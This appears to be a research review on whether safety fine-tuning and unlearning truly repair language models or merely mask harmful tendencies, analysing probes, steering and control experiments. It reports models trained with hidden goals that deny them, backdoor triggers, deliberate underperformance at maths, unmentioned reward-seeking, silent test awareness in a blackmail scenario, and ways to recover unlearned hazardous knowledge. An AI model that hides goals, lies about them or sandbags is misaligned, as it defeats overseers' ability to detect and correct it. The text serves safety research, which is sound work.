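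The table suggests the answer may differ between models. In GPT-2, weakening the neurons that promoted toxicity reproduced almost all of the reduction in toxic text. That looks more like repair, because the causes of toxic text had become weaker. In Llama 3.1, the same change accounted for only 12% of the reduction, and most of the rest appeared only after the researchers included the neurons that opposed toxicity. That looks closer to masking, because the push towards toxicity was largely unchanged while the opposition to it had grown stronger. The researchers added the groups of neurons one after another, and a different order could give different shares. It is also debatable whether opposition spread over the whole network counts as a separate blocking mechanism.

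After DPO, part of the models' tendency to write toxic text was still visible in their outputs. All four scored between about 0.19 and 0.25 on prompts designed to draw out toxic text. The scores lack a comparison with a model that never learned to write toxic text, which might also score above zero on such extreme prompts.

### Partisan text in Llama 3.1

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) makes a similar claim about political bias. It compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably, using several rounds of DPO as part of that training.

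The probe came from a companion paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), which trained it to tell Republican from Democratic authors using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 of the Instruct model's 32 layers, the probe ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time, though many of the tweets had no political content. The model's activations seem to contain more partisan information than appears in its answers.

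For the comparison, Tam gave both models 84 prompts, such as "Abortion access in America should be", along with some about cooking and other everyday subjects. Each prompt's partisan score is the projection of the layer-18 activation vector h onto the probe's direction ω:

s = h · ω.

Positive scores are on the Republican side. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.235 in the base model and 0.07 in the Instruct model. Given the start of a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, the base model continued in the foundation's own voice, while the Instruct model described it as a conservative think tank and listed what it promotes.

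Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features, which are directions from a large learned dictionary. Five features responded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on President Biden or calls for progressive legislation. All five were inactive in the Instruct model on all 84 prompts.

These features had rarely been active in the base model either. Tam describes seven activations out of a possible 420, three of them on prompts about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. The Instruct model also used fewer features of every kind, 244 across all the prompts compared with 706 in the base model. Some of the fall in the partisan scores may therefore reflect a general change in how the model processes prompts. Comparing the spread of scores along unrelated directions would help show how much.

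The five features were still present in the Instruct model. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam identified them from the congressional tweets that activated them most strongly in that model, so the model could still represent partisan content when it read some.

### What happened when Tam steered the models

The steering experiment tests more directly whether the models use these features. Tam pushed both models along two of the political features, three style features, and the full partisan direction, using 12 prompts. When Tam pushed them strongly along the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model described their purpose. When Tam pushed them along the progressive feature, the base model argued for the programmes, and the Instruct model again stayed close to neutral description.

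Tam concludes that training severed the causal pathway from partisan features to text while leaving the representation intact. Adding αd to h changes the partisan score by α(d · ω) in any model, so the score had to shift by exactly the same amount in both models. Tam takes this identical shift to mean that the representations still respond to steering, but the useful evidence is the difference in the text.

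*The Amplifying Mirror* shows that "severed" is also too strong, because partisan activations could still produce partisan text. Tam steered the Instruct model along the full partisan direction and often reversed its stance. For example, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be more equitable and effective when steered left, and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. Some prompts didn't follow the expected pattern, and the model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way it was steered. Steering along single features may have been too weak or too narrow to have the same effect.

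Tam accepts that the Instruct model can be made to write partisan text again, and treats this as part of the argument. On this view, the model's neutrality is "functional, not structural", meaning that it behaves neutrally but still has the structure that would let it write partisan text. Its neutrality may therefore be fragile.

### Does neutrality require forgetting?

A model has to distinguish Republican positions from Democratic ones to write a balanced summary of the abortion debate or identify the Heritage Foundation as conservative. We should therefore expect a partisan representation to survive in any model that handles political questions well. This necessity argument is at least as strong for politics as for toxicity, because a balanced answer has to state the partisan positions rather than just avoid them.

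It is also unclear what tendency the mask would be hiding. The base model wrote as the Heritage Foundation when a prompt mentioned the foundation, and as the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group that Tam's scores placed on the left, when a prompt mentioned that. This looks like a tendency to continue a text in the voice its opening suggests. The Instruct model likewise wrote left-wing or right-wing text depending on which way Tam pushed it. These results show that it kept the ability to argue for either party, but not that it is secretly inclined towards one of them.

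The comparison between the two models has a further limitation, which Tam acknowledges in a footnote. The probe learned its direction from the Instruct model's activations, so its scores in the base model don't necessarily measure partisanship. Interpreting them would require a second probe trained on the base model. Without one, the fall from 0.235 to 0.07 shows that the base model's activations varied more along the probe's direction, but not that its partisan signal was stronger. The steering results provide some of the missing evidence, since pushing the base model along the political features made its text partisan in the expected way.

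Even in the Instruct model, the probe's scores don't transfer well from tweets to prompts. The 84 prompts scored 0.169 on average, while Republican tweets averaged 0.080. Taken literally, these scores would place the model's carefully balanced text further to the right than a typical Republican politician's tweets. Tam attributes part of this to a feature for formal, list-like writing, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets, and most of the rest to a constant from the tweets used to train the autoencoder.

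Tam worries that a long conversation could reveal a user's politics and gradually activate the partisan direction, leading the model to tell users what they want to hear. This would be a much better example of masking than steering provides, because the tendency would appear without anyone altering the model. The 84 prompts included no information about the user, so they can't show whether this happens.

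## Which experiments can separate leftover knowledge from a leftover tendency?

A repaired model and a masked one both behave well in ordinary tests, and a probe can find the harmful concept in either. To tell them apart, an experiment has to create conditions in which the two models would behave differently. Four kinds of experiment might do this.

| Test | If the concept is gone | If the fix repaired the model | If the fix masked the tendency |
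|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the suspected block | Little usable harmful output | No more harmful output than a control model gives | More harmful output than a control model gives |
| Measure the recovery cost | As high as for a model that never learned the subject | As high as for a model that knows the subject but never had the tendency | Lower than for either of those models |
| Ablate the concept | Little changes | Recognition of harm suffers and harmful output doesn't fall | Harmful output falls in conditions where the block had failed |
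| Look for harmful output under ordinary conditions | No more than a control model gives | No more than a control model gives | More than a control model gives in some conditions |

### Removing the suspected block

Refusal is the most obvious tendency that could hide a chat model's knowledge, and researchers can remove it by ablating the refusal direction. The test is most informative when the knowledge does not reappear. One experiment used versions of Llama-3-8B that had gone through unlearning, which is further training meant to delete particular knowledge. In one version, ablating the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but the model's score on questions about hazardous biology did not recover. The confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points, so refusal was not what kept the model from giving the right answers.

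A positive result is harder to interpret because almost any capable chat model will comply with some harmful requests once it can't refuse, even if it never had a harmful tendency.

### Measuring the recovery cost

If retraining brings a harmful behaviour back very quickly, something useful for that behaviour must have survived the fix. But it might only be knowledge, rather than a tendency to cause harm. A toxicologist would need less instruction than a plumber to learn to poison people, even if neither had ever wanted to hurt anyone.

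Separating the two takes two control models. Let F be the number of training steps that bring the behaviour back in the fixed model. Let K be the number needed by a control model that knows the subject but never had the tendency, and N the number needed by one that has neither. Then

N − F = (N − K) + (K − F).

N − K is the number of steps saved by knowledge alone, and K − F is the number of further steps saved that a surviving tendency could account for. If N were 1,000 steps, K 300 and F 280, the fixed model would recover more than three times as fast as the ignorant control, but knowledge would account for 700 of the 720 steps saved. Jain and colleagues' controls had little or no practice at the skill in question, so their experiments measured something closer to N − F.

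Very small networks show what recovery cost can reveal when researchers can also read the weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". They erased a clause in three ways:

- **Gradient ascent** runs training in reverse on examples of the clause.
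- **Task vectors** start from the weight changes that extra training on the clause would cause, and subtract them.
- **Distillation** trains a new network to imitate the old one on examples that leave the clause out.

The researchers then retrained each network for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded when it again detected 80% of the examples that satisfied the clause. The table gives the median for the runs that reached 80%.

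| Erasure method | Distance of weights from the original | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 epochs | 9 epochs | 37 epochs (54% never recovered) |
| Task vectors | 0.004 | 10 epochs | 10 epochs | 14 epochs (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 epochs | Never | Never |

A distance of 0 means that the weights encoding the clause point in the same direction as before, and a distance of 1 means that they are perpendicular to their old direction. The distilled network never trained on examples of the clause, so it is close to a control. The other networks relearned the clause about twice as fast as it did.

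Those networks could often recover the clause without seeing it again. Their weights moved almost exactly back along the path the erasure had taken, which random drift would not explain. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the clauses share features, so practice on one helps restore another.

These networks only recognise clauses, so a clause in them isn't much like a harmful tendency. The experiment can detect leftover knowledge, but the networks have no separate tendency to detect.

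### Ablating the concept

Suppose researchers ablate the harm concept from a fixed model. If the model used the concept only to recognise harm, it should become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It may then produce more harmful output because it fails to detect requests it should refuse, and that increase would not be evidence of masking.

If the concept helps drive a blocked tendency, ablating it should reduce harmful output. But a model that behaves well in tests has no harmful output to reduce, so researchers first need to find conditions in which the block fails and then ablate the concept there. Orgad and colleagues did something similar by editing models' weights. When they attacked the models in ways that prevent refusal, the edited models still produced much less harmful output than the unedited ones.

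Like Elazar and colleagues' ablations, these tests need a comparison with random directions. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors planted in 16 models, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Steering along a probe direction based on earlier work that had detected such models worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger.

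### Looking for harmful output under ordinary conditions

The most direct test is to vary the prompts without changing the model's weights. The prompts should cover conditions that might occur in use, such as a long conversation, an unusual format or a system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) on an unrelated subject. If harmful output appears under some of these conditions, the experimenter can't have created the tendency by changing the weights.

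An experiment can't prove that a model is repaired, because researchers may not have tried the condition that triggers the harmful behavior. Some harmful output will also look like a sign of a leftover tendency when it isn't one, such as a cruel speech that a user requested for a fictional villain.

### Why each test needs a control model

Capable models encode much knowledge about how bad people talk and act, and researchers can push them into imitating it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with individual features from sparse autoencoders. This produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in models that were initially aligned. Getting the same rate from a model with a safety fix would therefore not show, by itself, that a hidden tendency had come back.

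The relevant quantity is therefore a difference:

excess = harmful output from the fixed model − harmful output from the control model,

with both models under the same prompt, edit or retraining. An excess near zero means that the treatment would have had the same effect on a model with nothing to hide. Lee and colleagues' edit to GPT-2 lacked such a comparison.

### An experiment on inoculation prompting

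An August 2026 experiment on inoculation prompting shows how much difference a control model can make. Inoculation prompting is a way to prevent emergent misalignment when the training data contains bad behaviour. During training, each harmful example comes with a system prompt that describes the model as malicious. The developer omits this prompt when people use the model, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappears.

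There are two possible explanations for this. The prompt may account for the bad answers, so the model doesn't learn to behave badly in general. Or the model may become as misaligned as it would have without the prompt, but learn to show this harmful tendency only when the prompt is present.

The researcher fine-tuned five copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, and left a sixth unchanged. The table shows the share of misaligned answers each model gave to 41 questions unrelated to medicine. None of the models had its training prompt when answering.

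| Training data | System prompt during training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | None | 37.4% |
| Bad medical advice | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% |
| Bad medical advice | 2,500 paraphrases of that sentence | 16.7% |
| Bad medical advice | Neutral facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." | 14.3% |
| Correct medical advice | None | 4.0% |
| No further training | None | 3.7% |

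Another language model graded the answers, and the researcher discarded incoherent ones. The evil-assistant prompt reduced misaligned answers to the level of the untrained model without lowering the score on a test of general knowledge. Only the unprotected model scored lower than the untrained model on that test, with 69.4% compared to 75.2%.

The researcher then restored the training prompts and tested the models on a smaller set of eight questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The evil-prompt model had given no misaligned answers to these questions without a prompt, but with its prompt restored, 36.8% of its answers were misaligned. On its own, this result looks like a clear case of masking.

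| Model | System prompt in the test | Misaligned answers | Untrained model, same prompt | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil-prompt | Its training prompt | 36.8% | 39.7% | −2.9 points |
| Evil-prompt | A prompt with the opposite meaning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Neutral-fact | Its training prompt | 22.6% | 0.2% | +22.4 points |
| Neutral-fact | A prompt with the opposite meaning | 22.9% | 0.0% | +22.9 points |

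The untrained model, which had never seen the bad medical advice, misbehaved slightly more often under the evil-assistant prompt than the model trained with that prompt. The prompt alone is enough to explain the 36.8%. The evil-prompt model could still have a hidden tendency, but the prompt already makes the untrained model misbehave so often that a further tendency would be hard to detect.

The neutral-fact model has a hidden trigger. A sentence about mosquitoes in Iceland raised its misaligned answers from 0.4% to 22.6% and had almost no effect on the untrained model. The opposite claim, that Iceland has many mosquitoes, worked equally well, so the trigger can't depend on what the sentence means.

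The effect doesn't depend on the exact sentence either. Five factual statements absent from the training data, including "Venus rotates in the opposite direction," produced misaligned answers between 17.3% and 24.5% of the time. The untrained model gave none in 3,688 graded answers to the same prompts. When instructed to use complete sentences, the neutral-fact model gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time. This suggests that it responds to statements of fact, though one instruction is weak evidence.

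Real system prompts often contain factual statements, such as the date or what a product does. The neutral-fact model would therefore misbehave under ordinary conditions, without anyone altering it. That is strong evidence of a disposition that standard questions don't reveal. Unlike the usual case of masking, however, the experiment doesn't show an older tendency surviving a later fix, because inoculation takes place during the harmful training, so the tendency and its trigger formed together.

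### What the same models looked like inside

The researcher also computed a misalignment direction from the difference between the average activations of the unprotected and untrained models at layer 24. Removing this direction from the unprotected model cut misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random direction of the same size cut them only to 21.1%.

But the direction measured other things too. The model trained on correct medical advice behaved almost exactly like the untrained model, yet it had moved 61% of the way towards the unprotected model along this direction. Much of the supposed misalignment signal must therefore come from training on medical questions, whether the answers are good or bad. If the untrained model had been the only baseline, this harmless model would have looked badly misaligned.

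Using the correct-advice model as the reference removes most of this problem. On a scale where 0 is the unprotected model and 1 is the correct-advice model, the three models with training prompts scored between 1.32 and 1.84 when the prompts were absent, so they looked cleaner than the correct-advice model. With the prompts restored, they scored between 0.50 and 0.53, about halfway between the unprotected and correct-advice models. An internal measurement can therefore miss a tendency if researchers take it without the prompt that triggers the tendency.

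These scores don't separate the two models. The evil-prompt model scored 0.50 and the neutral-fact model scored 0.53, each with its own prompt, but only the neutral-fact model misbehaved more than an untrained model would have. The internal signal shows that something from the harmful training is active in both models, but the behavioural comparison was needed to show which one posed a new danger.

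The medical lesson itself may have been part of what was active. The researcher scored, from 0 to 1, how closely answers to new medical questions matched the bad advice in the training data. The evil-prompt model scored 0.048 without its prompt and 0.787 with it, slightly above the unprotected model's 0.765. The neutral-fact model rose from 0.473 to 0.772. The evil-prompt result also needs a control, because an order to be malicious might lead any model to give bad medical advice, and the researcher doesn't report how the untrained model scored under that prompt.

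The experiment covers one base model, one dataset and one training setup, and the researcher warns that larger models may behave differently. The 39.7% figure depends on how well Qwen's original safety training resists an evil-assistant prompt. With a more resistant model, the difference between the two kinds of prompt could shrink or reverse. The tests "without a prompt" still had one, because Qwen's chat template inserts a default system prompt.

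The researcher registered the main behavioural comparisons before training began, but added the internal measurements with restored prompts and the unseen factual statements after looking at the data. Another planned test was to steer each model along the misalignment direction and measure how much steering it took to make the model misaligned, on the assumption that a model with a hidden tendency would need less. This test failed because the models with training prompts became incoherent before half of their answers were misaligned.

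### A persona that exists before and after the misbehaviour

A feature that can cause misalignment seems to exist in OpenAI's GPT-4o before any harmful fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

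To find out what had changed, the OpenAI team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, using text from its original training. They then looked for features that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning and tested them in four steps:

1. Run the original and the misaligned models on 44 questions that tend to reveal misalignment.
2. Pick the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most.
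3. Steer the original model towards each feature, and keep those that make it misaligned without making it incoherent.
4. Steer the misaligned models away from those features, and check that their behaviour improves.

Of the ten features that stood out, the team called the most powerful a "toxic persona" because in ordinary text it activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they steered the original GPT-4o towards it, the model answered like a comically evil character. Several others related to sarcasm or satire.

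The original GPT-4o already had the toxic persona feature and behaved well. If the feature's presence were a sign of a masked tendency, the original model would have one too, as would any other model trained on enough fiction. The change in the feature's average activity was much more informative, and it perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among those examined.

The team took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 small training steps, misaligned answers were down to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. The toxic persona also became less active as the misaligned answers declined.

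After retraining on health advice, though, its activity stayed above the original level. That model was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The team suggests that training on a different subject mainly suppresses the broad misbehaviour, while training on the same subject does more to undo the original training. This is a candidate for masking because the same model has both a raised internal signal and a leftover tendency to write insecure code.

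Raised activity preceded or accompanied bad behaviour in other models too. With 5% bad training data, the feature was more active but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero as the share of bad data increased. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests also scored zero on the standard questions while the feature was more active, but it was more deceptive in other tests.

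Even so, activity above the original level doesn't prove that a retrained model would misbehave. The case would be stronger if such a model relapsed under ordinary conditions. Dubiński and colleagues' models did relapse after similar retraining, when a prompt resembled the insecure code they had been trained on. Measuring the toxic persona's activity in models like those, with and without that cue, would show whether it predicts which of them relapse.

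### When the survival of knowledge is itself the failure

Developers sometimes want a model to lose knowledge and not just a tendency. If the aim is that nobody can use a model to plan a cyberattack, removing its inclination to help is not enough, because an attacker who gets hold of the weights could retrain it to help. The necessity argument doesn't justify leaving the knowledge in place, since a model can recognise a request for attack instructions without knowing how to carry out the attack.

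*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a rough measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, partly to test unlearning methods. A method does well if it lowers a model's score on these questions while preserving the model's general abilities.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. On the standard test, where a model picks a lettered option, accuracy had fallen towards chance. The researchers instead compared the probability that each model gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer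 still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly (Infobae, *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento*, 2026).

With four options, guessing would put the correct answer first about 25% of the time, so "most" is well above chance. The fairest baseline would be a model never trained on cybersecurity, since the wording of a correct answer may make it look plausible even without knowledge of the subject. That model would probably score above 25%, but it is unlikely to score high enough to explain the whole result.

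The methods seem to hide knowledge in two ways. Those that did best on the standard test behave like a backdoor. Certain neurons become 20 to 100 times more active when the model reads about cybersecurity and show little activity on other text. These neurons add noise that disrupts the model's calculation of the answer. This works only if the model can still recognise text about cybersecurity, so that ability must survive along with the knowledge.

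In models fixed by other methods, the answer seems to form in the middle layers before later layers suppress it. The damage is less selective and also affects text on other subjects.

Infobae also reports a test that resembles removing the suspected block. In some of the models, undoing a small part of what unlearning had changed restored lost answers, while undoing randomly chosen parts had almost no effect. This comparison is much better evidence than a probe could provide, because it shows that those particular changes were blocking the answers. The study did not measure whether any of the models could give real help with an attack.

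Deletion may be difficult partly because models don't store a fact in a single place. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that breaking a model's recall of a single fact usually required altering many neurons. Most of these neurons represented related ideas, so removing them could damage knowledge that the developer wants to keep. A method that deleted the dangerous facts might therefore score worse on current tests than one that only hid them.

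Prompts alone can also reveal supposedly deleted knowledge. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten information, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested that they had not. *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the researchers recovered the facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

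A model that regains deleted facts after retraining may be remembering them or learning them again. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in 2024, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) describes. They retrained models on some of the deleted facts and then tested them on other deleted facts that nobody could work out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Since the retraining data didn't contain the answers, the models must have kept most of them.

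Higher test scores can also exaggerate how much knowledge a model has regained. In the experiment on unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, one intervention raised scores on hazardous biology questions in several models. The researcher read two of those models' responses to questions where their answers had changed, and only 40% to 47% of the responses gave reasoning that supported the correct answer. In another model, a different intervention raised the hazardous biology score by 28 percentage points but also raised the general knowledge score by 30, so the model had probably recovered from overall damage.

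Some developers are trying to avoid the problem by keeping dangerous knowledge separate from the start. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a July 2026 study of a training method that isolates such knowledge in modules developers can switch on or off. AE Studio (2026), which led the research, says in a press release that a model released without the modules behaved as if it had never learned the information, even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. In the study, the modular model also matched the performance of separate models trained from scratch. This approach can't help with a model that has already finished its original training, because its dangerous knowledge is mixed in with everything else.

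## When does an internal signal count as evidence of masking?

An internal signal is evidence of masking if masked models show it more often than repaired ones do. Someone who finds a concept of deception inside a well-behaved model therefore needs two rates, one for each kind of model. Bayes' rule combines them with how strongly that person suspected masking beforehand:

odds of masking after the finding = odds before × P(finding | masked) / P(finding | repaired).

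The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the model is masked, divided by its probability if the model is repaired. Suppose the probability of masking starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If a probe can read the concept in 99% of masked models and 98% of repaired ones, the ratio is about 1.01, and finding the concept raises the probability of masking to only 20.2%. A finding six times as likely in masked models as in repaired ones raises it to 60%. These rates are illustrative.

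| Finding | Rate in masked models | Rate in repaired models | Suspicion if the finding is present | Suspicion if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the concept | 99% | 98% | 20.2% | 11.1% |
| A more discriminating signal | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

Failing to find the concept would be fairly informative, but on these numbers it would happen with only about 2% of models.

The starting suspicion also matters. If it were 1%, the more discriminating signal would raise it to about 6%. Two independent findings of that strength would raise a 20% suspicion to 90%, but two probes trained on the same examples are far from independent, so the second would add much less.

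Nobody knows the true rates for real safety fixes, because measuring them would require a collection of models already known to be masked or repaired. The closest substitutes are models in which researchers have planted a tendency.

### Signals about the model's own action

Suppose a model is helping a customer write to an insurer, and the customer's draft contains a lie. Any model that understands the draft may represent deception while reading it. This signal is stronger evidence of masking if it becomes active as the model decides what to tell the customer about the policy, and if it concerns that answer rather than the draft. The evidence is stronger still if removing the signal changes the answer from false to true.

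Whether removing the signal makes behavior better or worse is important, because even a repaired model can have a harm signal that is active while it decides how to respond, concerns the answer it is about to give, and affects what it does. For example, steering Zhao and colleagues' models along the harmfulness direction made them refuse. Removing a signal like that should make a repaired model behave worse, while removing a signal that drives a harmful tendency should make the model behave better in conditions where the tendency shows.

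### Do deception probes track intent or topic?

Deception is the hardest case because an honest model needs the concept to spot lies in other people's text and to keep its own answers honest, but a model can also use the same concept to lie.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on a model with 70 billion parameters. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that the probes separated deceptive from honest responses with AUROC scores between 0.96 and 0.999. But as with harm probes, a deception probe could score highly by detecting a subject, such as fraud, rather than an intention to deceive.

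Researchers often train deception probes on a pair of contrasting instructions, such as one to answer honestly and one to lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that such probes also flag responses that aren't deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the paper concludes that the pairs capture deceptive intent more than particular content. This evidence is indirect, since an instruction to lie may also change a model's activations in other ways.

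They also found that deception involves more than one signal. Their best universal probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper bound, because they chose the matches after seeing the results. Still, a negative result from one deception probe is little evidence about the kinds of deception it wasn't built to detect.

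A better way to separate intent from topic is to keep the words the same and change what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) did this with versions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. Two of these models denied having the same goal, but only one of them had it, so only that model's denial was a lie.

Their probes are meant to detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model believes to be false, whether or not they are. They were trained on 163,016 transcripts in which the conversation shows whether the assistant is contradicting something it has been told. In the hidden-goal test, the conversation lacks this evidence, and the researchers removed the models' written reasoning. The probe still separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3%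 of the honest denials.

A topic detector would have flagged both equally often. A flag from this probe has a likelihood ratio of about 31, which would raise the probability that a model has the goal it denies from 20% to 89%.

Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe distinguished lies from honest denials with a median AUROC of 0.908. The probabilities the models gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked "Did you respond truthfully?" did about as well, with a median of 0.913. Ordinary cases would probably be harder, because the researchers kept only lies that a separate monitor had recognised from the model's written reasoning, and only honest denials that it had not flagged.

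### When the deceptive persona is inactive

One of the eight models steered enterprise customers who asked about computer chips towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. The system prompt identified each user as an enterprise customer or a free user, and the model behaved like the original model for free users. When either group asked about this goal, it denied having it.

| Customer named in the system prompt | False denials flagged | Honest denials flagged | Likelihood ratio | A 20% suspicion becomes |
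|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 94% | 2% | 47 | 92% |
| Free | 2% | 2% | 1 | 20% |

The model had the same weights and the same disposition to promote Bird Labs to enterprise customers in both rows. Someone who examined the model only as a free user would have learned nothing about that disposition. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may "believe" it has no hidden goal. Similarly, the misalignment signal in the inoculation study looked normal until the training prompts returned.

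The probe also had difficulty with a model trained to do badly at mathematics. Its AUROC on the model's denials was 0.63, but this rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers suggest that without the example, the model may not have believed it had the goal.

These results suggest a basic limit on using deception probes to look for masking. If a safety fix blocks a model's tendency to lie, the model tells the truth in tests, and a probe for knowing falsehoods has nothing to detect. Asking the model about its own tendencies gives it something to lie about, but this helps only if the model represents the tendency when it answers.

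### Deception, ignorance and the traces of training

A model may give a false answer because it doesn't know the truth. To separate ignorance from concealment, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs*, started with questions about cities, films, players and songs that a model could answer. They used DPO to train it to answer some of them wrongly or evasively, then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training, to check whether it still knew the answers. The jailbreaks recovered 75.4% of the correct answers, and the researchers kept only those cases. They call these cases deception, and they call it hallucination when the model gives a wrong answer because it never knew the right one.

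A classifier that read the model's activations distinguished deception from hallucination with 81% accuracy, but it labelled 44.5% of the correct answers as deception. It seems to have been much better at detecting whether the model knew the answer than whether the model was withholding it. Even if the classifier had caught every withheld answer, a label of "deception" would be only 2.2 times as likely for a withheld answer as for a correct one. Such a label would raise the probability that an answer was withheld from 20% to 36%.

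The steering results better distinguish deception from hallucination. Lu and colleagues could switch roughly 30% to 50% of cases between correct and deceptive answers, in both directions, but had no comparable success with hallucinations. We would expect this if steering can bring out an answer the model has but can't supply one it lacks.

Fine-tuning also leaves traces of its own, which researchers can mistake for a sign of dishonesty. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) made two versions of each of five models, one trained on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. In four of the five, a linear probe could tell the versions apart almost perfectly within the first few layers.

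In the control experiment, fine-tuning left an almost equally readable trace whatever the training data contained. This trace was mostly separate from the honesty signal. The honesty signal fell to near chance when Zolfaghari reworded the questions, so it depended heavily on phrasing. Steering gave no reliable evidence that the honesty signal affected the models' answers, partly because steering strong enough to change the answers also made the text less fluent.

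Safety fixes usually involve fine-tuning, so we should expect a probe to distinguish a model's activations before a fix from those after it, whether the fix masked a tendency or repaired it, and even if the fix had nothing to do with honesty.

### Translating activations into text

A probe answers only the question its designer chose. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that produces open-ended descriptions instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbaliser AV, turns an activation vector h into a paragraph of text. The second, the reconstructor AR, tries to recover the vector from that paragraph alone. Training minimises the average squared error,

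L = E‖h − AR(AV(h))‖².

If the text leaves out something important about h, the reconstruction gets worse. The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. But nothing in the loss requires the text to be true, and the descriptions often contain invented details. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They checked this only for claims about the text the model was reading, because they had no independent record of what the model was "thinking".

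One of their cases shows why the timing of a signal matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite an instruction to report results accurately. The descriptions of its activations mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer. A search for deception anywhere in the response would have counted this as a hit, but the researchers interpret it as the model registering a discrepancy, not planning to deceive. A second technique, which traces the causes of a particular output, supported their interpretation. It showed that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on its own answer.

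Another case nearly meets all the conditions for a discriminating signal. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it represented the reward before it produced a number. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference at a single token of the system prompt. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, and adding random vectors had less effect. This is good evidence that the signal influenced the model's answer, although the researchers note that its behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

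### What does test awareness show about disposition?

The same method showed that Opus 4.6 often registers that it is being tested without saying so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one response, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

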